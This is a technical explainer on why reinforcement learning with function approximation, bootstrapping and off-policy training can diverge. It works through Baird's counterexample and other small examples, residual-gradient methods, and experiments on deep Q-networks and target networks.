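# The deadly triad: why reinforcement learning can diverge

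## The three ingredients and how they interact

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many of its methods estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. Under certain conditions those estimates grow without limit, even when the correct estimate is zero for every situation. The deadly triad is the three features of a learning method that together make this possible: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training.

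### Values and the temporal-difference update

The learner, or agent, deals with its environment in discrete steps. At each step it finds itself in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and lands in a new state. A policy is its rule for choosing actions: for every state, the probability of each action. The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted sum of all the rewards to come,

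R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the next one still counts for about 37% of its size. With γ = 0.5 it counts for practically nothing. The value of a state under a policy is the expected size of this sum when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. An action value is the same quantity for an agent that takes some particular action first and only then follows the policy.

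An agent that knows the value of each action under the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, without looking ahead. Sutton's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a tutorial from the NIPS machine-learning conference of December 2015, illustrates this with an environment of two states and two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Under the best policy, the actions are worth 130.39 and 133.77 in one state, and 166.23 and 146.23 in the other.

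The agent has to learn these values from experience. It can use the Monte Carlo method, which follows the policy to the end of an episode, adds up the discounted rewards and averages the totals over many episodes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates an estimate after a single step. It relies on the Bellman equation, which says that the true value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. After each step, the agent therefore moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward it received plus γ times its current estimate for the new state.

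In a small problem each state can have its own entry in a table. In a large one the agent computes its estimates from weights. The simplest scheme is linear: a list of numbers x(S), the features, describes each state S, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w·x(S), with one weight per feature. The TD update is then

δ = R + γ w·x(S′) − w·x(S)

w ← w + α ρ δ x(S)

Here S is the state the agent has just left, S′ is the state it has reached, and R is the reward it received on the way. The target is R + γ w·x(S′), and the TD error δ is this target minus the current estimate w·x(S). The step size α, a small positive number, sets how much of the error one update corrects. The final factor x(S) spreads the correction over the weights in proportion to the features of S, so a weight whose feature is zero does not change. The ratio ρ matters only when the agent follows one policy while learning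 the values of another. It is the probability of the action under the policy whose values the agent is learning, divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. This ratio is 1 when both policies give the action the same probability, and 0 when the policy being learned would never take the action, in which case the weights do not change.

The weights appear twice in δ, once in the estimate and once in the target. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error would differentiate both. The TD update differentiates only the estimate and treats the target as a constant, which is why Sutton calls it a semi-gradient update. It usually learns faster as a result, but there is no guarantee that each small step reduces some fixed measure of error.

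### Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training

Function approximation means computing values from a set of shared weights, usually far fewer than there are states, so that what the agent learns about one state carries over to others. In Sutton's example from simulated robot soccer, 13 continuous measurements, mostly distances between players, describe the state. A table could not hold every combination, so the learner turned the measurements into roughly 40,000 binary features, of which about 400 equal 1 at any moment. One update therefore changes some 400 weights, and with them the value of every state that shares any of those features. A deep neural network does the same thing with features that are harder to interpret. Sharing weights makes large problems manageable because the agent can estimate the value of states it has never encountered.

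Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another current estimate, or, in Sutton's phrase, learning "a guess from a guess". TD learning does this, unlike Monte Carlo learning. The advantage is speed, because the agent can learn from every step without waiting for the final outcome.

Off-policy training uses a different distribution of transitions from the one the target policy would produce. The target policy is the one whose values the agent is learning, and the behaviour policy is the one that chooses the agent's actions. The standard example is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It learns action values, and its target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. An agent that always takes the action it currently believes best may never discover a better one, so it has to experiment.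 Q-learning lets it do this while learning the values of a policy that doesn't experiment.

Less obviously, dynamic programming, the classical way of computing values when the probabilities of the environment are known, is also off-policy. It sweeps through all the states and updates each in turn. Although no agent is acting, the sweep updates every state equally often, while the target policy would visit some far more often than others.

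Sutton identified the danger of this combination in a 1995 workshop paper, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analysed it thoroughly in 1997. The name "deadly triad" came later, with the 2015 tutorial. It is also the heading of a slide in *Off-policy methods with approximation*, an undated set of lecture slides that includes pages from drafts of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The finished second edition, published in 2018, has a section with the same title.

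### One transition, over and over

Those draft pages contain an example small enough to work by hand. It has two states, A and B, and a single weight w. The feature of A is 1 and the feature of B is 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. A has only one action, which always leads to B with a reward of 0.

Suppose the weight w starts at 10, the step size is 0.1, and γ is very close to 1. The agent moves from state A, which it values at w = 10, to state B, which it values at 2w = 20. The TD error is nearly 10, so the update raises w to about 11. But B's estimate depends on the same weight, so it rises to about 22. The next time the agent makes this move, the error is about 11 and w rises to about 12.1, so the error grows with each update instead of shrinking.

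The algebra is short. The reward is 0, so the TD error is

δ = γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

and since ρ and the feature of A are both 1, the update becomes

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = (1 + α(2γ − 1))w

Every update multiplies the weight w by the same constant. That constant exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5, because adding one unit to w raises the estimate for A by one unit and its target by 2γ units, so the target moves further than the estimate. A smaller step size slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.098, which takes w from 10 to about 115,000 in a hundred updates. With α = 0.001, w still doubles about every 700 updates. A negative starting weight diverges to minus infinity in the same way.

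Removing any one of the ingredients stops the growth. If A and B had separate entries in a table, raising A's value would leave B's at 20, and A's would climb towards 20 and stay there. If the target were the reward that followed, as in Monte Carlo learning, it would not depend on w, and w would settle at the average of the rewards the agent received.

The weight diverges in the example only because the agent updates A repeatedly and never updates B. This can't happen in on-policy training, because an agent that follows the target policy must leave B each time it arrives there, and leaving B triggers another update. Suppose the episode ends after B with a reward of 0. After the first update, w is 11 and B's estimated value is 22, but the target for B is 0. The TD error is −22 and the feature of B is 2, so w drops from 11 to 6.6. One pass through both states cuts the weight by a third overall,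 and further passes take it to zero, the correct value.

B might lead to a third state with an even higher estimate, which would keep the update at B from lowering B's estimate. That state would then need a still higher one after it, and so on. With no rewards and γ below 1, the chain has to end at a state whose estimate exceeds its target, and the update there pulls the weights back. Off-policy training can skip this correction. At B, the behaviour policy can take an action that the target policy never takes. Then ρ is 0, so the update at B does not correct its inflated estimate, which is still used in the target for A.

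This is only part of an environment. Leemon Baird had published a complete one with the same defect in 1995.

### Where the danger does and does not come from

With only two of the three ingredients, instability can be avoided but may still occur, so Sutton's summary, "Any two without the third is ok", is a little too generous. With linear function approximation and on-policy training, TD learning provably converges when the target policy stays fixed. When the policy changes as the agent learns, the guarantee is only that the weights stay bounded, and they may keep fluctuating. For nonlinear approximators such as neural networks, Sutton mentions a known counterexample even with on-policy training, which he considers very artificial.

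He also rules out several other causes. Control, in which the agent improves its policy while it learns, is not to blame, because divergence also occurs when the policy is fixed and the only task is to estimate its values. Nor is ignorance of the environment or random sampling, because dynamic programming, which uses the exact probabilities, can also diverge. Complicated approximators are not required either. The two-state example supports all of these claims, since it diverges with one fixed policy, no randomness and a single weight.

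In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) identifies the moving target as the root cause of divergence. Bootstrapping methods generally do not minimise any fixed objective. They compute their targets from their own estimates, which can create a self-reinforcing loop. The loop is harmless when values are stored in a table, because each full sweep of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This guarantee can fail when states share weights, because correcting the estimate for one state may make the estimate for another less accurate.

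### Which ingredient could go

If any two of the ingredients are tolerable together, the natural response is to drop one. Function approximation is the hardest to give up, because tables are impractical for large problems and grouping states into a manageable number of bins is usually too crude. Some least-squares methods keep all three ingredients and remain stable, but the memory and computation they need grow with the square of the number of weights. For the soccer player's 40,000 features, that means matrices with 1.6 billion entries.

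Learning without bootstrapping is possible, but it takes more computation and data. A Monte Carlo learner has to store everything that happens between making a prediction and seeing the final outcome, and it can't learn until then. It also tends to learn more slowly, because when it returns to a state, it doesn't use what it already knows about what follows.

Bootstrapping often helps in experiments, even though a known error bound is looser with it. Many methods have a parameter λ that runs from 0 (full bootstrapping) to 1 (none). For on-policy learning with linear values, Sutton quotes a bound by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, under which the final error is at most (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1. Yet λ = 1 did very poorly in all four of the experiments he presents alongside the bound.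 The bound describes the worst case after unlimited training, while the experiments reflect how much an agent learns from limited experience, which is usually what matters. Bootstrapping can still hurt where the features describe the states badly, as seems to be the case in Tetris.

Off-policy training seems the easiest of the three to give up. One can replace Q-learning with Sarsa, an on-policy method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. Sutton compares them on a small grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and falling off a cliff gives -100. Both agents move at random 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and keeps falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa takes those moves into account, so it learns a safer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. Its path is not optimal, but it is good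 enough for many purposes.

The stronger argument for keeping off-policy training is that an agent may need it to learn many things at once. Someone walking through a town might want to predict how long it would take to get home, or what they would see if they turned left. Each prediction depends on a different way of behaving, and the person can follow only one at a time, so learning the predictions in parallel requires off-policy training. Reusing old data is also off-policy, because an earlier version of the policy produced it.

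Many developers have recently stopped using a learned value function, and therefore bootstrapping, when training language models. Murphy describes GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which adjusts the policy directly. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, often about eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Developers drop the value function more to save time and memory than to improve stability, since training a value network alongside the policy takes about twice as much of both. However, the method is statistically inefficient because it assigns no separate credit to the intermediate steps of an answer.

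## Baird's counterexample

By 1995, researchers had proved that several reinforcement learning algorithms converge when each state has its own entry in a table. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, set out to show that the same algorithms can easily become unstable when a function approximator, even a linear one, replaces the table. He also proposed an alternative algorithm that provably converges.

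Baird's counterexample has six states arranged as a star. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the five outer states lead to the inner one under the target policy, while training samples all six equally often. The weights then grow without bound.

### The textbook version

Sutton and Barto's textbook uses a slightly modified version of the problem, which *Off-policy methods with approximation* sets out in full. It has seven states, six of which are called the upper states. Each state has two actions. The "dashed" action leads to one of the upper states at random, and the "solid" action leads to the seventh state. The behaviour policy takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so all seven states are equally likely to come next. The target policy always takes the solid action, so an agent following it would reach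 the seventh state after one step and stay there. Every reward is 0, and γ is 0.99.

The value estimates use eight weights, of which only w₈ is shared between states. The estimated value of upper state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and that of the seventh state is w₇ + 2w₈.

This should be an easy problem. The correct value of every state is 0, and setting the weight vector to 0 or any other multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, −2) gives exactly those values. With eight weights and seven linearly independent feature vectors, the approximator can represent any set of state values, just as a table could.

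Suppose the weights start at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 1), which gives each upper state an estimated value of 3 and the seventh an estimated value of 12. When the behaviour policy takes the dashed action, ρ is 0 and the weights do not change. When it takes the solid action, ρ is 7, which offsets how rarely the policy takes that action. On average, the agent's updates therefore match a dynamic-programming sweep that computes an update for each of the seven states and applies their average. The sweep is easier to follow because it is not random.

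Take one sweep with α = 0.01. Since the target policy leads to the seventh state from everywhere, all the states have the same target, 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 for each upper state and −0.12 for the seventh. The feature that goes with w₈ is 1 in the upper states and 2 in the seventh, so w₈ changes by

(0.01/7) × (6 × 8.88 − 2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.076

The upper values rise to about 3.13, towards their target. But the seventh value also rises, from 12 to about 12.15, although its own error alone would have lowered it slightly. This raises the target for the upper states by more than their estimates have risen, so their TD error grows from 8.88 to 8.90.

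### Reducing eight weights to two values

The upper states start with equal values and receive equal updates, so they stay equal. Let u be their common value and z the value of the seventh state. The TD errors are γz − u for an upper state and −(1 − γ)z for the seventh. Adding up what one sweep does to the weights gives

change in u = (α/7) [10(γz − u) − 2(1 − γ)z]

change in z = (α/7) [12(γz − u) − 5(1 − γ)z]

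The 10 in the first line consists of 4 from the upper state's own weight, which has a feature of 2, and 6 from w₈, which all six upper states push in the same direction. The 12 in the second line is that same push on w₈, counted twice because the seventh state's feature is 2. Collecting terms,

change in u = (α/7) [−10u + (12γ − 2)z]

change in z = (α/7) [−12u + (17γ − 5)z]

This pair of linear equations has two growth rates, the eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix. Their sum is −10 + (17γ − 5) = 17γ − 15. Their product is −10(17γ − 5) + 12(12γ − 2) = 26(1 − γ), which is positive for any γ below 1, so if the rates are real, they both have the same sign as their sum. If they are complex, the values oscillate, and the sign of the sum determines whether the oscillation grows. With small steps, the values therefore diverge when γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88, and shrink to zero when it is lower.

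At γ = 0.99 the larger rate is about 1.67. With α = 0.01, the estimates eventually double about every 290 sweeps. After 1,000 sweeps, u is about 564 and z is about 677. As in the one-transition example, a smaller step size only delays the divergence.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

On-policy training updates only the seventh state, since that is where the target policy stays. Each update changes z by −5α(1 − γ)z, a cut of 0.05%, so z shrinks steadily to 0. The upper values change only through w₈, by two fifths as much as z does, so as z falls from 12 to 0, they fall from 3 and settle at −1.8 instead of their true value of 0. On-policy training doesn't correct this error because the target policy never returns to those states.

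Replacing the target with the true return, which is 0 everywhere, removes bootstrapping. The changes in u and z become (α/7)(−10u − 2z) and (α/7)(−12u − 5z), with growth rates of −2 and −13. Both values go to 0, even though the sweep still updates all states equally often.

With a table, each upper value u changes by (α/7)(γz − u), and the seventh value z changes by −(α/7)(1 − γ)z. Since z no longer depends on u, it shrinks to 0, and the upper values then go to 0 too.

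Baird's problem can diverge even when the training data is closer to on-policy than a uniform sweep. Repeating the stability calculation with different proportions of updates shows that, at γ = 0.99, it diverges whenever the six upper states together receive more than about 14% of the updates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives an even simpler case. It completes the one-transition example by having the second state lead back to itself. The values are again w and 2w, the rewards are 0 and γ is 0.99. Kang puts 99% of the updates on the first state, and w grows. If a fraction p of the updates goes to the first state, the average change in w is α(1.02p − 0.04)w, so w grows whenever p exceeds about 4%.

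### Fitting the targets exactly

In Baird's problem, the agent would converge if it chose weights that matched all seven targets exactly after each sweep. The approximator can represent any values for the seven states, so this would be equivalent to using a table. One might therefore blame the divergence on the small, partial updates.

In 1996 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example in which even the best possible fit at every step diverges. The two states again have values w and 2w. The first leads to the second. The second returns to itself with probability 1 − ε and ends the episode with probability ε. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 is exactly right. If the current weight is w, the targets are 2γw for the first state and 2(1 − ε)γw for the second. No single weight can match both in general, so the agent chooses the new weight w′ that minimises the sum of squared errors:

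(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2(1 − ε)γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 2γw + 4(1 − ε)γw, or

w′ = γ(6 − 4ε)/5 × w

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 1.11, so the weight doubles about every seven steps. In general, the weight diverges when γ is above 5/(6 − 4ε), which is possible only if ε is below 1/4.

Here, too, the divergence comes from how the errors are weighted. The sum counts both states equally, but an agent that starts in the first state visits it once and the second 1/ε times on average. Weighting the squared errors by those visits changes the multiplier to γ(4 − 2ε)/(4 + ε), which is always below 1. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy thank Sutton for pointing out that their counterexample disappears when the states come from running the process itself, and say that this started them on the work that led to their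 convergence proof. They also prove a converse, that for any sampling distribution over two or more states chosen in advance, even a uniform one, there is an environment with a single weight and no rewards in which TD learning diverges.

### Are any two ingredients safe?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* repeats the rule that any two ingredients are safe together and supports it by comparing Baird's problem with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program. TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping, but it learned the values of the same policy that produced its games.

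TD-Gammon's success does not prove the general rule, because there are on-policy counterexamples.

The first is the nonlinear one that Sutton considers very artificial, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed for the purpose. The environment has three states in a ring. At each step the process stays where it is or moves on to the next state, each with probability 1/2, and there are no rewards. Training is on-policy, which here means visiting the three states equally often. The three estimated values depend on a single parameter θ. Plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, they trace out a spiral as θ increases, slowly moving away from the origin, where the correct values lie. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) writes such a function explicitly, giving state s the value

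(a(s) cos kθ + b(s) sin kθ) e^(εθ)

with k = 0.866 and ε = 0.1. Each full turn then roughly doubles the distance from the origin.

To form the target, averaging over the next state halves the point's distance from the origin and rotates it by 60 degrees, and discounting brings it a little closer still. A table could move directly towards this target and would converge. But the approximator has to stay on the spiral, so it can follow the rotation only by increasing θ, which also moves the values further from the origin. The new target is rotated by another 60 degrees, so θ keeps growing.

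Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, answer part of the question. They study functions for which multiplying every weight by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this property, but the spiral does not. For such functions, on-policy TD learning keeps bringing the values back to a bounded region around zero, whose size depends on the rewards and γ. The result does not rule out the values growing large between returns, and it applies to the average update with vanishingly small steps, not to learning from random samples. They also find that the spiral does not cause divergence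 if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often as the opposite one, because TD learning is then true gradient descent.

A second exception involves a policy that changes during learning. Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, designed a task in which an agent starts at position 0 on a line and makes two moves of any size. Each move incurs a small penalty that grows with the square of its size, and the agent receives a final penalty equal to the square of its end position. The best plan is to stay still. The agent picks the moves that look best under its current estimates, with a little random noise added.

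They report divergence for TD(1) and Sarsa(1), which learn from complete returns and so do not bootstrap. The returns also come from the agent's own policy, so function approximation is the only one of the three ingredients present. But the weights determine the agent's moves, which in turn determine the returns, so the target still depends on the weights. Since the moves can be of any size, the returns can grow along with the weights. With finitely many actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, the returns would stay bounded.

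These TD and Sarsa results come from simulations. Fairbank and Alonso proved divergence only for related algorithms that learn the slope of the value function, then reused the same settings in the simulations. Their run with TD(0), which does bootstrap, ended in a cycle instead of growing forever, so it failed to converge but did not diverge in the sense of Baird's example.

All three ingredients can also be present without divergence. Baird's behaviour policy is fixed, but Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that Q-learning with linear values stays bounded if the behaviour policy follows the current estimates closely enough. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) then worked out how fast the weights reach the bounded region. Their agent usually favours actions with higher estimated values but occasionally picks at random, and it scales down its preferences as the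 weights grow so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. They leave the Q-learning update unmodified. The guarantee is only that the weights end up within some bound, and they may never settle on particular values.

### Baird's remedy: the residual gradient

Baird's own solution was to stop treating the target as a constant. The residual-gradient update differentiates the next state's value as well:

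w ← w + α δ (x(S) − γ x(S′))

When the TD error is positive, the update pushes the current state's estimate up and the next state's estimate down. In the one-transition example, where the values are w and 2w, the multiplier on w changes from 1 + α(2γ − 1) to 1 − α(2γ − 1)². With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the first update lowers w from 10 to about 9.04 instead of raising it to nearly 11.

The method converges because it is true gradient descent on a fixed quantity, the mean squared Bellman error. A state's Bellman error is its TD error averaged over the possible next states. The mean squared error can't fall below zero, and each sufficiently small step reduces it on average, whichever distribution the states come from. The argument also covers nonlinear approximators, although the method may then stop at a local minimum.

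Baird noted that the residual gradient method can learn very slowly, and the seventh state of the textbook example shows why. That state leads back to itself, so x(S) − γx(S′) is only (1 − γ)x(S), and the two parts of the update almost cancel. With α = 0.01, training on that state alone takes about 1,400 updates to halve its value under ordinary TD learning and about 140,000 under the residual gradient. The same slowdown happens to a lesser degree whenever consecutive states have similar features and γ is close to 1.

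Baird therefore proposed a wider class, residual algorithms, which blend the two updates to combine the speed of TD learning with the convergence guarantee of the residual gradient. They multiply the extra term γx(S′) by a number φ between 0 and 1, where φ = 0 gives ordinary TD learning and φ = 1 gives the residual gradient. In the one-transition example, w shrinks if φ is above 1/(2γ), or about 0.505 when γ is 0.99.

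Random transitions create another difficulty. The gradient of the squared Bellman error is a product of two averages over the next state, one of the TD error and one of its gradient. An agent that uses the same observed next state for both gets the average of the product instead. It therefore minimises the mean squared TD error, which Kang shows is equal to the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. The agent can reduce that variance by giving the possible next states values that are closer together than their true values.

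*Off-policy methods with approximation* gives an example with three states, a table of values and γ = 1. State A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The one-sample method gets A right but gives B a value of 3/4 and C a value of 1/4. Every squared TD error is then 1/16, whereas the average under the correct values is 1/8.

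The solution is to draw two independent next states from the same starting state, one for each average. A simulator can do this by returning to the starting state and sampling again, but an agent in the real world normally observes only one next state. If the transitions are deterministic, the two draws are identical, so one is enough.

Even then, minimising the Bellman error may give the wrong values. Suppose A is two states that look identical to the approximator, one always leading to B and the other always to C. Every transition is now deterministic, so the residual gradient needs no second sample, but it still gives B and C the values 3/4 and 1/4, while ordinary TD learning finds the correct ones. Two environments can also produce exactly the same stream of features, actions and rewards but have different weights that minimise the Bellman error, so no amount of such data can determine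 which weights minimise it. Later gradient-TD methods avoid this by minimising a different error that the data do determine.

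## Deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games

Researchers designed all the examples so far to make learning fail, but the deep Q-network (DQN), one of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, combined the same three ingredients. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented DQN in 2013 and developed it further in 2015, and it learned to play many Atari 2600 video games. It computes action values with a deep neural network and updates them by one-step Q-learning, so it uses function approximation and bootstrapping. Q-learning is also off-policy, and experience replay makes DQN's training more off-policy because the agent trains on random samples of stored transitions, many of which come from earlier versions of its policy.

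In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained many variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to find out when the combination leads to divergence in practice. They varied how much of each ingredient the agent used.

### How the experiment varied each ingredient

To vary bootstrapping, they changed the number of rewards in the update target. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

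R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value of the state reached)

The agents used targets of 1, 3 and 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, ten steps reduce the weight on the bootstrapped estimate from 0.99 to about 0.90, which weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it. If the second state in the one-transition example, with values w and 2w, leads back to itself and the agent updates only the first state, the ten-step target is 2γ¹⁰w, or about 1.81w, so w still grows. The target falls below w only at 69 steps or more. Longer targets also introduce error when the data are replayed, because an earlier policy chose the actions along the way and these agents do not correct for that.

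To vary the function approximation, they used four sizes of network, with 64 to 512 units in the last hidden layer. They expected larger networks to diverge less because a more flexible network can change one state's value with less effect on the others, which makes it more like a table that stores each value separately.

For off-policy training, they used prioritised replay, which samples a transition more often the larger its TD error was when the agent last used it. The sampling probability is proportional to the error raised to a power of 0, ½, 1 or 2. A power of 0 gives uniform sampling. With a power of 2, a transition with ten times the error is sampled 100 times as often. They ran the prioritised versions with and without a correction that shrinks the updates for frequently sampled transitions.

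The fourth factor was the source of the next state's value. Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are off by random amounts, the highest estimate is almost certainly above 0. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another. The second network can be a target network, a copy of the main network that the agent refreshes only from time to time. This gives four possible targets:

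| Update target | Network that ranks the next actions | Network that supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | main | main |
| Target Q-learning | copy | copy |
| Inverse double Q-learning | copy | main |
| Double Q-learning | main | copy |

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 settings, combining four targets, three step counts, four network sizes and seven kinds of replay. They ran each setting three times on every game, for over 57,000 runs in all. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which was too short to reach the best possible scores but long enough to see how the values behaved. In settings that used a copy of the network, the agent refreshed the copy every 2,500 steps, or 625 weight updates.

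The agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a γ of 0.99, so no true value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in absolute value. Any estimate beyond that bound must be wrong, even though the true values are unknown. Van Hasselt and colleagues call exceeding the bound soft divergence, whether or not the estimate later recovers.

### Results

The values did not grow enough to overflow the computer's number format in any run. This supported the first of six hypotheses, that unbounded divergence is uncommon in deep Q-learning. However, soft divergence occurred in 61% of the Q-learning runs.

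The next two hypotheses were that taking the values from a separate network would lower the rate, and that correcting the overestimation would too. The results supported both. Inverse double Q-learning, which corrects the overestimation but still takes its values from the main network, lowered the rate to 33%. Double Q-learning, which corrects the overestimation and takes its values from the copy, had a rate of about 10%. Double Q-learning and target Q-learning were the most stable of the four methods.

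Less bootstrapping also lowered the rate, as predicted. For Q-learning, it fell from 94% with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. Stronger prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The rates were up to 10% higher without the correction for uneven sampling.

Contrary to the prediction, Q-learning had soft divergence more often with larger networks (67% of runs) than with small ones (53%). Double Q-learning stayed at about 10% for every size. A larger network can represent the values more accurately, but updating one state can still change the values of others, as Baird's problem shows.

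Settings with inflated values usually scored worse. Some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. An agent can choose well if it ranks the actions correctly, and inflation that affects all their values similarly can preserve that ranking. The largest networks were also a partial exception, with many of the best scores as well as the most inflated Q-learning values.

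The best-scoring setting combined plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, the second-largest network and uniform replay. Plain Q-learning was the least stable of the four targets, but ten-step returns and uniform replay both reduce soft divergence, so the agent did not need a target network. Its median score across the games was about 75%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

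### How inflated values recover

In many runs, the estimates rose quickly to over a million and then fell back below 100. Linear examples such as Baird's never do this. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the pattern by adding one weight, u, to the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The values w and 2w become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The agent learns both weights, and u starts at 0. The estimates at first seem to diverge, as in the original example, but then return to the correct value of 0.

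To see why, suppose the second state leads only to itself, γ is 0.99, and the agent updates both states equally often in very small steps. At first the second value is twice the first, so the target for the first state is too high and w grows. The same errors push u up. As u grows, the ratio of the second value to the first, (2 + u)/(1 + u), gets closer to 1. When u reaches about 47.5, the second value is only 2% higher than the first. The downward correction at the second state then outweighs the upward push at the first, and w starts to shrink. If w starts at 1, the two values climb from 1 and 2 to above 2,000 before they fall to 0.

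The extra weight lets the approximator change how strongly the two states are linked, which fixed features can't do. A deep network also learns its own features, so it may change the links between states in the Atari runs too, but the experiment did not test this directly.

### Limits of the experiment and later measurements

None of the 336 settings removes an ingredient of the triad. Uniform replay is still off-policy, ten-step returns still bootstrap, and no agent used a table. The experiment shows that soft divergence becomes more common with more bootstrapping or more uneven sampling, but not how much would remain with on-policy data. The link between soft divergence and scores is only a correlation. Ten-step returns, for example, spread information about a reward to earlier states faster, which could improve play even if the values were stable. The threshold of 100 misses many errors,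 such as an estimate of 90 for a state worth 5.

The lack of overflow is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. The agents used the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a huge error does not cause a proportionally large step. Yue and colleagues predicted in 2023 that, in networks trained with Adam on a fixed dataset, diverging values would grow polynomially instead of exponentially. Such values could take a long time to overflow.

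More recent experiments have found runs that do diverge. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated robots, with several weight updates per environment step. The extra updates make better use of scarce data but also involve more bootstrapping from the same transitions. Most of the 612 runs used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a value network. They stopped a run when its average value estimate exceeded a million in absolute value or its loss exceeded 100 million.

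With four updates per step, this happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs on a walking task and 11 of 32 on a four-legged robot, but in none of the 40 runs on three other tasks. The runs on each task differed only in their random seed. The growth rate of the estimates by step 15,000 correctly predicted which of two runs would fail sooner 78% of the time on the walking task and 98% on the four-legged robot.

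Bu and colleagues chose conditions that make divergence common. Their value networks had 2,048 units per layer and none of the usual normalisation. Standard networks with 256 units per layer kept their estimates bounded on the walking task, even with 16 updates per step, although those runs lasted only 40,000 steps. The experiment also can't rule out that some estimates in the stopped runs would have recovered, as they did on Atari. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hussing and colleagues, which found that value divergence explained failures that others had blamed on overfitting to early data.

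### What a target network does

In the Atari experiment, target networks made soft divergence much less common. To see why, suppose the agent freezes the copy for K updates and then overwrites it with the current weights. In the one-transition example, let w̄ be the frozen weight. The target 2γw̄ now stays still while w moves towards it. After K updates, the weight is

w = w̄ × [1 + (2γ − 1)(1 − (1 − α)ᴷ)]

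With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, ordinary TD learning multiplies w by more than 11,000 in a hundred updates. If the agent refreshes the target network only once in that time, w only doubles. But it doubles again after the next refresh, so the target network slows the divergence without stopping it. Van Hasselt and colleagues note the same for Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, as does Kang for his two-state example.

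If the copy stays frozen long enough, the main weights reach the best possible fit to its targets. Training then amounts to repeated least squares, which can diverge, as the 1996 example showed. But exact fitting converges in Baird's problem, so a long enough freeze should too. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested this in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Learning diverged when they refreshed the copy every 1, 5 or 10 updates and converged when they refreshed it every 500 or more. For the textbook version of the problem, the earlier reduction to two values gives a threshold of about 77 updates.

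Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why freezing the targets helps in some problems and not in others. For linear values and a fixed policy, they write the average effect of each refresh as

w ← w + M(b − Aw)

The matrix A and the vector b depend on the features, the data and γ, and the correct solution satisfies Aw = b. Only M depends on K. It is the step size when K is 1 and approaches the inverse of a matrix of feature products as K grows.

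With a single weight, M is a positive number, so it can change the length of the step but not its direction. In the one-transition example, A is 1 − 2γ, which is negative when γ is above 0.5, so every choice of K moves w away from zero. With several weights, M can also change the direction of the step, which is how a target network prevents divergence in Baird's problem.

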